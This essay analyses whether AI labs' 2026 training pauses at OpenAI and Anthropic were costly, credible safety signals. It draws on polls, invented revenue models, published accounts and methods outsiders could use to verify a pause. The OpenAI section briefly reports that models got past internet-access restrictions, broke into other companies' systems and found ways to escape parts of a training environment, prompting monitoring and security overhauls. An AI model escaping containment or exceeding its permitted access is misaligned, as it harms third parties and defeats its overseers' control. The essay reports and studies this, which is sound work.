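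CBS News asked directly about companies' motives, but only for encouraging people to use AI. Big majorities said the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said they wanted to advance science and medicine and to simplify everyday tasks. Many people evidently think these companies have both selfish and public-spirited motives, so someone could believe that a lab wants power and still believe that it paused because it was worried.

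A suspicious public needs stronger evidence. The official in the earlier invented example began with a 0.40 probability that the lab was sincere, and an imperfect test of whether the pause was real was enough to tip the official towards trusting the lab. For a member of the public who begins at 0.20, the same test would raise the probability only to 0.34, while a clear view of a real cost would raise it to 0.71.

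Americans like the idea of slowing AI development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. More than half of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be good, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people might therefore welcome a pause without asking what the lab gave up, so a lab could win their approval with quite a small sacrifice.

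People can approve of a pause without trusting the company that made it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Someone could hold all these views and still think that companies pause only when it suits them. People who distrust the companies have an extra reason to want outside rules.

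The AP-NORC, Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac polls all came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

### An experiment on a training pause

Researchers could adapt Quek's design to test how people respond to a pause. The Quek survey opened by telling participants that "it is sometimes difficult to know the true intentions of other countries", and a new version could say the same of companies. Everyone would then read that a leading AI company had delayed its next big training run by six weeks for safety reasons, while continuing to sell its current models. Each participant would see one of six endings:

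- nothing about cost
- a reminder that the company will lose some sales because its next model will arrive later
- the same reminder, with a figure of $200 million
- the same reminder, with a figure of $5 billion
- the $5 billion figure, with the explanation that the company would have spent the money on chips and staff
- the $5 billion figure, with the news that the company's shares rose 16% that day

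Participants would estimate how much the company had given up, rate how likely it was that safety was the main reason for the delay, and say whether they approved of it. They would also say whether they would believe the company's next warning about AI. The questions need to be separate because people might approve of a delay while doubting its motive.

If the plain reminder raised people's estimates of what the company gave up, that would be evidence of opportunity cost neglect. If the estimates rose but the sincerity ratings didn't, people would be noticing the cost without crediting the company for it. Comparing the two $5 billion endings that don't mention shares would test whether people give a figure more weight when they know what the company would have done with the money. The ending about shares would test whether people trust a sacrifice less when the company seems to profit from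 it.

The groups would need to be larger than Quek's. Each group would need about 325 people to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22, the average in the meta-analysis. Detecting an effect of 0.16 with the same probability would take about 610 per group, or nearly 3,700 people in all. With 140 per group, the experiment would fail to detect an effect of 0.22 more than half the time.

Participants might also take a large dollar figure as a hint that they ought to be impressed. Frederick and colleagues dealt with a similar worry in their phone experiment by having students list other purchases in what looked like an unrelated study. Researchers could use a separate task to ask some participants how a late product affects a carmaker's sales, before they read about an AI company whose announcement doesn't mention cost.

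The $200 million ending may matter most in practice. Quek's results suggest that stating a small cost could fail to improve a company's credibility, or even reduce it. A company whose pause cost little would then have a reason not to publish the figure, and outsiders could reasonably take its silence as weak evidence that it hadn't given up much.

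## The accounts of a lab that stops training but keeps selling

Even a lab that wanted to publish the cost of its pause would have to estimate it, because most of the cost is sales that never happen. The estimate compares what the lab earns with what it would have earned if it had kept training:

C = Σₜ (Nₜ − Pₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ − S

Nₜ is the lab's revenue in month t if it doesn't pause, and Pₜ is its revenue if it does. The monthly discount rate r makes a dollar lost in two years count for less than a dollar lost now. S is the spending the lab saves by pausing, discounted in the same way. It includes the cost of serving customers the lab fails to win.

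Only P ever appears in the lab's accounts. The lab's own finance staff can only forecast N, and they have to guess part of S because the savings depend on what the lab would otherwise have spent.

Outsiders could try to estimate N from a similar lab that kept training. But frontier labs compete for the same customers. A customer who switches lowers one lab's revenue and raises the other's, so the gap between their revenues would overstate the loss.

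Past growth is not much help either. *Anthropic, Amended*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), projects that Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters after September 2026 will total $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's rate. The cost of a six-week delay would have to be very large to be noticeable against that $112 billion difference.

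### An invented lab

Suppose a lab earns $5 billion a month, and its next model would add $1 billion a month from the start of month six. The lab delays training by six weeks, so customers get the model in the middle of month seven instead. These figures are invented, but the lab is about the size of Anthropic, which averaged $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026.

| Revenue, $ billion | No pause | Pause | Pause, and 5% of customers leave |
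| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months 1–3 (when the lab pauses) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Months 4–6 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Months 7–9 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 16.75 |
| Months 10–12 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 |

The delay alone costs the lab $1.5 billion in sales, none of it in the quarter of the pause. The last column adds the sales lost when customers tire of waiting and move to a rival for two years, starting when the late model goes on sale. These customers account for 5% of the lab's $6 billion in monthly sales, so it loses $0.3 billion a month, or another $7.2 billion over the two years.

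That brings the total to $8.7 billion, or about $7.7 billion discounted at 10% a year. Nearly two-thirds of the $8.7 billion comes after the first year. Yet someone looking only at the last column would not see revenue fall in any quarter.

A lab that loses revenue loses less than that in profit, because it no longer has to serve the customers it lost. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that Anthropic spent about 15 cents on computing to serve each dollar of sales. At that rate, losing $8.7 billion of revenue means losing about $7.4 billion of profit. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses companies for investors, had estimated from computing data that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. On that estimate, the lost profit would be $3.8 billion, about half as much. The two estimates may count different costs.

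### What happens to the chips

The lab's accounts for the quarter of the pause can look better than they would have without it, depending on what the lab does with the chips it had set aside for training. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lab's costs for the quarter are $8 billion for computing and $5 billion for everything else, and that the training run would have used $0.6 billion of that computing during the six-week pause.

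| $ billion, in the quarter of the pause | No pause | Spending avoided | Chips idle under fixed contracts | Chips moved to inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Computing | 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Other costs | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Profit | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

If the lab hasn't yet committed to renting the chips, it can decline to rent them, which raises its profit by 30%. Most of this saving is temporary, because the lab still has to pay for the training run when it starts.

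If the lab has a fixed contract, it pays for its chips even while they sit idle, so its accounts for the quarter are the same, to the dollar, as they would have been without a pause. Adding this $0.6 billion to the $1.5 billion cost in later sales would count the same loss twice. The lab would have paid for the chips anyway, and the loss from leaving them idle is the new model's delay, which the $1.5 billion already covers.

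If customers want more than the lab can supply, it can use its training chips for inference and sell more use of its existing models. The table assumes that each dollar of computing moved this way brings in $2 of sales. The lab then earns an extra $1.2 billion immediately, offsetting most of the $1.5 billion it loses later. At $2.50 it would break even, provided no customers left, and above that the pause would make money. Anthropic averaged nearly $7 of sales per dollar of computing used to serve customers in the first half of 2026, though extra capacity probably earns less than average. Some of the gain will also be lost later, when the delayed run needs chips that could have served customers.

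A pause that pays for itself is useless as a costly signal.

A lab's accounts improve when it stops training because US accounting rules make companies count nearly all research spending as a cost when it happens, while a model brings in revenue only after release. Cutting research therefore raises profit immediately, before it lowers revenue. The effect could be large at a lab with heavy losses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's reported results for 2025 as revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. If OpenAI had been able to cancel $5 billion of research spending that year, its operating loss would have shrunk by almost a quarter without its customers noticing any change.

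### Anthropic's revenue and computing bill

Anthropic's accounts up to September 2026 show how much a lab's results vary for reasons other than a training pause. The revenue and operating results below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The computing costs and first-quarter revenue come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. Subtraction gives the other first- and second-quarter figures.

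| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |

Anthropic's revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion. Its operating result worsened by about $1.5 billion between the second and third quarters. The company attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Sacra also reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. A pause that saved or cost the company $0.6 billion would be easy to miss among changes of this size.

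The net loss is even less informative. Anthropic's was $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of that came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing.

An outsider probably wouldn't spot a dip in computing costs either. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, describes growth equivalent to about 41% a quarter. If that continued, the bill would reach $13.9 billion in the last quarter of 2026. A saving of $0.6 billion would reduce it to $13.3 billion, still 35% more than in the quarter before.

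Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work wouldn't show up in its accounts either. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter. The transferred staff are presumably still paid, so the payroll would hardly change.

None of the published accounts covers the delay, which began in November. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus mentions holding back pretraining for more than a month. If Anthropic's next model was about as far from release as the invented lab's, it would start losing sales in the spring of 2027. It may lose a little revenue sooner from the postponed product launches.

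### How much computing a pause frees

A pause frees more chips at a lab that uses most of its computing for research. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. Epoch AI interprets reported figures to mean that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between the two that year, after using the larger share for research in 2024.

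Anthropic has since shifted further towards research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Kahn puts that spending at $2.4 billion, which would be 27% of the bill and leave about $6.5 billion for research. Kahn's figure for research is $9.7 billion, more than the whole computing bill, so it probably includes other costs such as salaries.

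If the same split held in the third quarter, six weeks of all Anthropic's research computing would cost about $3.6 billion. The delay affects only the part spent on pretraining. Labs generally spend most of their research computing on other things, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. This makes $3.6 billion a rough ceiling. The true figure could be well below half of it, though a big run may take a larger share of the chips while it lasts.

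The share of a lab's computing that goes to training could grow. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, discusses a shift of computing from inference to training as recursive self-improvement gets closer. If that happens, a pause in a few years would free a larger part of a lab's chips and give it more computing to sell.

### Whether Anthropic could save the money or use the chips

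Anthropic probably couldn't avoid much spending in six weeks. Its 2 November prospectus listed $895.4 billion in commitments, slightly below the later $900.9 billion. The November total excluded $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less firm, because someone can end the contract or because it depends on conditions such as the supplier finding finance. But Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only $4.3 billion of this is part of the $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. Nearly all the rest is due too late for its flexibility to help a lab that pauses now.

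The largest exception is SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic under contracts that either company can end on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing from May that put the price at $1.25 billion a month. By November, after a further agreement, Cape Fear Advisors put it at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither company can give notice before January 2027, when the first of two initial periods ends. So Anthropic couldn't have saved money by ending even its most flexible big contracts during a delay that was due to end in January.

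Short-term commitments made up about half of the third-quarter computing bill. Anthropic might be able to let some of them lapse, but they may largely be the SpaceX computing already discussed. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue in that quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this closely matches Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term computing, but doesn't conclude that they are the same.

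SpaceX's filings show that outsiders can sometimes learn about a lab's spending from its suppliers. But they still wouldn't learn much about a pause, because SpaceX charges Anthropic for access to the chips. If the fee is fixed, SpaceX earns the same whether Anthropic trains a model on the chips, serves customers with them or leaves them idle.

There is much better evidence that Anthropic could have found other work for its chips. It chose to buy billions of dollars of short-term computing at prices it describes as significantly higher than those in its long-term contracts. A company with chips to spare wouldn't do that, though some of the shortage may have been in computing for research.

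Customers were short of capacity too. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by the technology analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of these limits come from the plan a customer chose, so they don't all reflect a shortage of chips. But the shortage extended beyond one company. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had found in June that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process and labs charge for, seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

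More capacity would be worth a lot to Anthropic. In *AI*, a newsletter post based on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) puts the gain from opening the company's new data centres early at $1.3 billion for each month. Moving chips between jobs should also be fairly easy. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips across its suppliers. The software also makes it harder for any one supplier to work out what the company is doing overall.

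Anthropic probably used part of the freed capacity for smaller experiments and part for customers. If customers got a large share, its revenue for the last quarter of 2026 will be higher because of the delay. A sceptic could then cite the best quarter in the company's history as proof that it gave up nothing, and nothing in the accounts would refute this.

### How fast customers switch

In the invented example, $7.2 billion of the $8.7 billion loss comes from customers who leave, so the total depends mostly on how many leave and how long they stay away. If the same 5% came back after three months, their absence would cost the lab $0.9 billion, and the total loss would fall to $2.4 billion.

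Business customers can switch labs quickly. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a particular task best. They can also shift the work back after the next release. An early loss of customers is therefore more likely than in a market with long contracts, but assuming that they would stay away for two years looks too pessimistic.

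Anthropic's slow third quarter supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz says people disliked three of its Opus models in a row, yet revenue grew by 47%. Some customers may have left altogether, but it seems more likely that many kept using Claude and gave some of their new work to a rival.

Partial switching of this kind is hard to see in the accounts. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. An average customer in that group could have moved a fifth of its work to OpenAI and still spent about seven times as much with Anthropic as it had a year earlier.

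The loss could also be sudden if a big customer left. The five largest brought in about 25% of revenue over the nine months, or 5% each on average, so one company's departure could account for the whole loss in the invented example. Outsiders might hear that the company had left but would still need to know why. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A lab that had recently paused might be tempted to count revenue lost that way as a cost of the pause.

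Anthropic could also lose revenue by enforcing its own rules. It estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue over the nine months. If it cut them off during a training pause, outsiders would see revenue fall about as much as in the example and couldn't tell whether the pause or the enforcement had caused it.

Usage data are quicker but rougher than the accounts. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models, ranks them by the tokens they process. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was third and Claude Opus 5 was ninth. A lab's ranking might slip within days of a rival's release. But OpenRouter warns that tokens don't translate directly into spending, and OpenAI had been cutting its prices aggressively.

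Signed contracts that customers have not yet fully paid for could give an earlier warning than revenue. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future sales under such contracts, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is less than one quarter's revenue, so most of its future sales are exposed to competition, though Kahn reports that the company has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. If customers expected a training pause to make Claude fall behind its competitors, they might refuse to sign such deals, and the contract total could stop growing a quarter or two before revenue did.

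## What outsiders could check in the training pauses of 2026

Outsiders had to judge the training pauses of 2026 mostly from what the labs told them, because they could find so little in a lab's financial accounts. Before Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI halted training twice, each time after its models got past restrictions on their internet access. In the first case, the models did so to break into other companies' systems.

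### OpenAI's two-week halt

News of the first halt came out in early August, when OpenAI told Axios that it was pausing some work on Astra, an unreleased model that might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. A White House official said the company had told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

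OpenAI published the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then approved those jobs to restart one by one. Many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller-scale training and testing continued, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products did too.

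The two-week halt was therefore one of several stoppages with different start and end dates. It seems to have ended by the time OpenAI described it, but Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal". Multiplying a daily training bill by fourteen would have left out the cost of the other stoppages.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. Its only number was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covers. Monitoring $1 billion of inference would cost about $200 million, but OpenAI didn't publish how much inference it monitors. Monitoring is a continuing cost of training more carefully, which OpenAI would bear even if it never paused again. The Next Web's *OpenAI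 puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't bill customers for the monitoring, though Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, thinks it could lead to higher prices in the long term.

Other evidence suggests that the halt disrupted research fairly little. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had peaked in mid-August, at the highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The count doesn't measure the size of experiments, so many small ones may have replaced a few big ones, but researchers were evidently still running experiments.

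Astra also reached customers quite soon. OpenAI had released it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and people were using it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The release came within five weeks of the first Axios story, so the halt probably cost OpenAI no more than a few weeks of Astra sales. Holding back the largest run would delay a later model, and nobody outside the company knows when that model was due.

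### OpenAI's 11-day halt

OpenAI's second halt was shorter but broader. After an incident on 20 September, the company stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which they used tools, according to the OpenAI report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Customers kept the products they already had. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The broader pause was presumably a little shorter, since OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the affected run.

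News of this halt's start reached outsiders much faster than news of its end. The press was reporting the pause by 27 September, but OpenAI didn't describe the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. No outside observer appears to have reported the restart before then. Reuters presented it as new in a headline the next day (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Someone relying on these announcements could have believed that the halt lasted 33 days, three times its real length.

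A Chinese financial news item, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, gives the wrong date for the incident, 2 September, so a reader who knows when the halt ended would think it lasted almost a month.

The late news of the restart matters because a lab bears most of the cost of a training halt only for as long as it stays stopped. OpenAI stopped bearing most of that cost three weeks before outsiders had any reason to stop giving it credit for the halt. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since a detailed security report takes time to write. But a lab could exaggerate its sacrifice just by announcing its restart late.

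OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This commits the company to very little, because the company decides when it is confident. In its report on the incident, OpenAI set somewhat firmer conditions. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions, and then do more red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses.

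By late October there was some evidence that OpenAI had done this work. The company described a new offline training environment and the ways its models had found to escape from parts of it. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several new flaws in the company's internal systems. This evidence makes it more likely that OpenAI was worried about security, but it doesn't help outsiders estimate what the 11-day pause cost.

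OpenAI has acknowledged "a real competitive cost" from slowing down, again apparently without giving a figure. Altman had been similarly general a week before the halt. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he said that focusing more on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. A sincere chief executive might well say this, but an insincere lab would also hope to gain that confidence from a pause.

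Experts interviewed by a Russian business radio station immediately doubted that OpenAI was willing to give its competitors time, and thought the decision to pause might be partly public relations (BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*). OpenAI had been short of chips for its customers nine days before the incident, so the halt would have eased that shortage if the company could move some of its training chips to ChatGPT. Anyone could have checked whether OpenAI reopened Pro sign-ups while training was stopped. Either result would have been weak evidence, because 11 days is a short time to move chips from one job to another and OpenAI might have been adding capacity anyway.

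### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic paused less of its work than OpenAI did in September, but planned to pause for longer. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. It kept selling its current models, continued smaller-scale research and moved some staff to safety projects. Outsiders mostly learned of this on 30 November, when part of the delay had already passed. The company's prospectus also mentions a delay of more than a month.

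Amodei measured the cost only in lost time and gave no dollar figure. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

Amodei also stressed that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If that's true, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's halts, because a lab whose models have just broken into another company's systems has to find out how it happened, whether or not it cares much about safety in general. OpenAI did tell reporters that its new safeguards were more than a reaction to the July breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

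Outsiders can check a pause more easily when an emergency prompted it, because an emergency leaves evidence. The companies that OpenAI's models attacked could confirm that something had gone wrong, and roughly when. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that its managers looked at their security in the autumn and found it inadequate.

In announcing the delay, Anthropic admitted something to its customers that a lab interested only in its image might have preferred to keep quiet. In August the company had said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But three months later Amodei wrote that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time.

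The press again blurred the difference between training and release. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, first says Anthropic is holding off on releasing its next model, and only later explains that the company had delayed pretraining.

Anthropic's least visible step may matter most. Whenever it trains a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei presents this as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if a lab followed such a rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In his model, the training delay slows progress by only two to three days. These estimates are very uncertain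 and don't all refer to the same milestone, but on these numbers the waiting period slows progress several times as much as the training delay that made the headlines.

Customers and investors have almost no way to check whether Anthropic observes the waiting period. During those 14 days the new model would be running inside the company, perhaps on safety research, and only Anthropic's staff and evaluators could see whether someone was also using it to design its successor. The rule applies to each new frontier model, so outsiders would have to trust the company every time.

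Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. Amodei argues that by leading the industry, Anthropic can pull other labs towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks these practices are "still woefully inadequate", and that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic also encourages the others to race. On this view, proof that the delay was expensive would show that Anthropic is willing to lose money to keep its standards, but not that the standards are high enough.

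Even the loss of competitive position is open to dispute. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that safety problems had also forced OpenAI to slow down by about as much in the autumn. If so, Anthropic may end up about where it stood against OpenAI in the summer, though it would still lose ground to labs that hadn't stopped, such as Google and the Chinese developers. Dearnaley suspects that the American labs worry less about the Chinese ones than they used to, because they have made it harder for others to copy their models by training on the outputs.

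### A natural gap between runs

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether there was any way to know the delay was real. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining models and would have spent the next few weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Labs don't pretrain their biggest models continuously, so a lab could announce a pause between two runs and give up very little.

The timing partly fits this suspicion, because Anthropic had released two new models three weeks before the announcement. But a company that was just moving on to the next stage would probably want to keep its reinforcement learning team in place, and some of the people Anthropic moved to safety projects came from that team.

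Jacob Young replied to Archimedes that Amodei had stated the delay so publicly that someone at the company would expose it if it were a cover for racing ahead. The commenter Afterimage added that faking a pause now would throw away Anthropic's trustworthiness for very little gain.

These replies work well against an outright lie. Suppose (the figures are invented) that someone thinks there's a 30% chance that Anthropic never planned to start its run in November, and a 60% chance that staff would expose such a lie within a few months. If nobody does, the chance that Anthropic lied falls to about 15%:

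(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) ≈ 0.15

A more likely worry than a lie is that Anthropic planned to start in November and then found in October that its data or software wouldn't be ready until Christmas. The decision to wait for better security would then be genuine but cost almost nothing. Staff would have nothing to expose, and most of them wouldn't know how close the run had been to starting, so outsiders could learn nothing about the cost from their silence.

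The best evidence would be documents written before the decision, such as the run's schedule, its chip reservation and a list of unfinished work. If the run was scheduled to start in the second week of November and the chips were booked, Anthropic lost most of the six weeks to the delay, or less if the data wasn't ready.

### Delays without a safety explanation

Labs often run late for reasons unrelated to caution. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed the release of Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Elon Musk promised xAI's Grok 5 by the end of 2025, then moved the date to early 2026. Delays in getting chips, cooling equipment or a grid connection can also hold up a training run.

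If Meta had said publicly that it was holding Behemoth back to study its risks, outsiders would have seen the same thing, an unreleased model.

A company can delay a model both for safety and because the product isn't ready. The Information reported in December 2023 that Google had postponed launch events for its first Gemini model because it handled some requests in languages other than English unreliably. Google announced the model within days but held back the most capable version until February, saying it was still completing safety checks and refining the model. Both reasons may have been true. How much Google gave up for safety by waiting depends on whether the model would otherwise have been good enough to sell, and even Google probably couldn't have calculated the amount precisely.

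Outsiders are unlikely to contradict a lab that describes an ordinary delay as a safety pause. A lab that delays a model partly because of safety concerns, but mentions only performance, gets no credit for its caution.

### Checks that don't rely on the lab's announcement

Outsiders have several ways to check a pause without relying on the lab's announcement, but these provide better evidence that training stopped than of what the pause cost.

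| Check | Whether training stopped | What stopping cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | No | No |
| Detailed power data | Sometimes, for a big pretraining run | No |
| Chip suppliers' records | Often, for the chips they supply | Whether the chips went idle |
| Records made by the chips | Yes, if they cover all the lab's chips | What the chips did instead |
| Staff who speak out | They can expose a false claim | Only if they know the original plan |
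| Embedded evaluators | Yes | A good estimate, if the lab shares its plans and forecasts |

#### Satellite images and electricity

Satellite images help measure how much computing capacity a company is building. Epoch AI, for instance, uses them with permits and other public documents to estimate the power capacity of large data centres, partly from the cooling equipment outside. But that equipment is the same whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers. Thermal images can show from a building's heat that something is running inside, but not whether it is a training run.

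Electricity data is more promising, because pretraining and inference use power differently. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same calculation in step, then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this caused sudden swings of tens of megawatts across a data centre. Inference consists of many separate requests, so its power use tends to be smoother from second to second and to follow customers' working day.

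An observer with second-by-second power readings might therefore notice a big pretraining run starting or stopping. But the readings belong to the utility and the data centre's operator, so an outsider would first have to get them. Operators also have good reason to smooth out swings in power use, because the swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) describes ways to do this with batteries, changes to the chips, or extra work that keeps the chips busy while they wait. A lab that smooths its power use for these reasons also hides its training.

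Reinforcement learning would be harder to detect than pretraining. Much of its computation consists of the model attempting tasks, which is a form of inference. So even good power data might have revealed Anthropic's delay but missed much of OpenAI's August halt.

Outsiders could learn little from total power use in either case. If a lab's power use grew as fast as Anthropic's spending on computing, which has roughly quadrupled each year, it would rise by about 17% in six weeks. Suppose pretraining took a fifth of the lab's computing and half of the freed chips stood idle, cutting power use by 10%. Total power use would still be about 6% higher after six weeks than at the start. Anthropic also rents chips from several suppliers in many places, some of which serve other companies too.

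#### Suppliers and records from the chips

Companies that rent out chips can see more than a satellite can. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could help regulators by keeping records and checking what kinds of work their customers run. They wouldn't need to read customers' data, because pretraining ties up a large block of chips for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them, which looks quite different from running a finished model for users.

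Anthropic's suppliers could probably tell whether a very large run had started on their own chips, and whether those chips were idle. They have little reason to publish this information. Their contracts presumably restrict what they can disclose about a customer. Some of them also compete with Anthropic, so people might not believe what they published. A regulator could require them to report the start of any run above a certain size.

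Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a stricter method in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors where the weights in a snapshot came from. Inspectors would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train on a secret supply.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many snapshots to catch a large run. If a run uses a fraction f of the lab's chip time and inspectors check n snapshots, chosen at random across chips and moments, the chance that they miss it completely is:

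P(miss) = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a training run used 10% of the chip time, 30 snapshots would miss it about 4% of the time. If it used 2%, they would miss it more than half the time, and inspectors would need about 150 snapshots to do about as well. So this method suits checking a promise not to start a very large run. It would be less useful against a lab that split the work into smaller pieces, and Anthropic said it would continue smaller experiments.

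Shavit's proposal is meant to enforce rules on large training runs, including rules agreed between countries, so inspectors would look for forbidden training. The same snapshots could show what the chips did during a pause, and so whether the lab had found profitable work for them. They couldn't show when a model would have gone on sale without the pause, or how many customers would have paid for it.

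*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, including remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections, and suggests combining several. For a single lab's voluntary pause, letting an outsider in to look would be much simpler than combining methods.

#### Evaluators and officials

Embedded evaluators can ask to see the list of training jobs and talk to the people who run them. They could confirm in an afternoon that no large pretraining run was under way, and would probably notice if one started. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

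METR and Redwood Research showed in October that outside groups with access to a lab can publish unwelcome findings, but they were looking for security flaws. An evaluator hired to judge safety might never ask when the lab had meant to start its next run, and the answers to questions like that would settle how much a pause cost.

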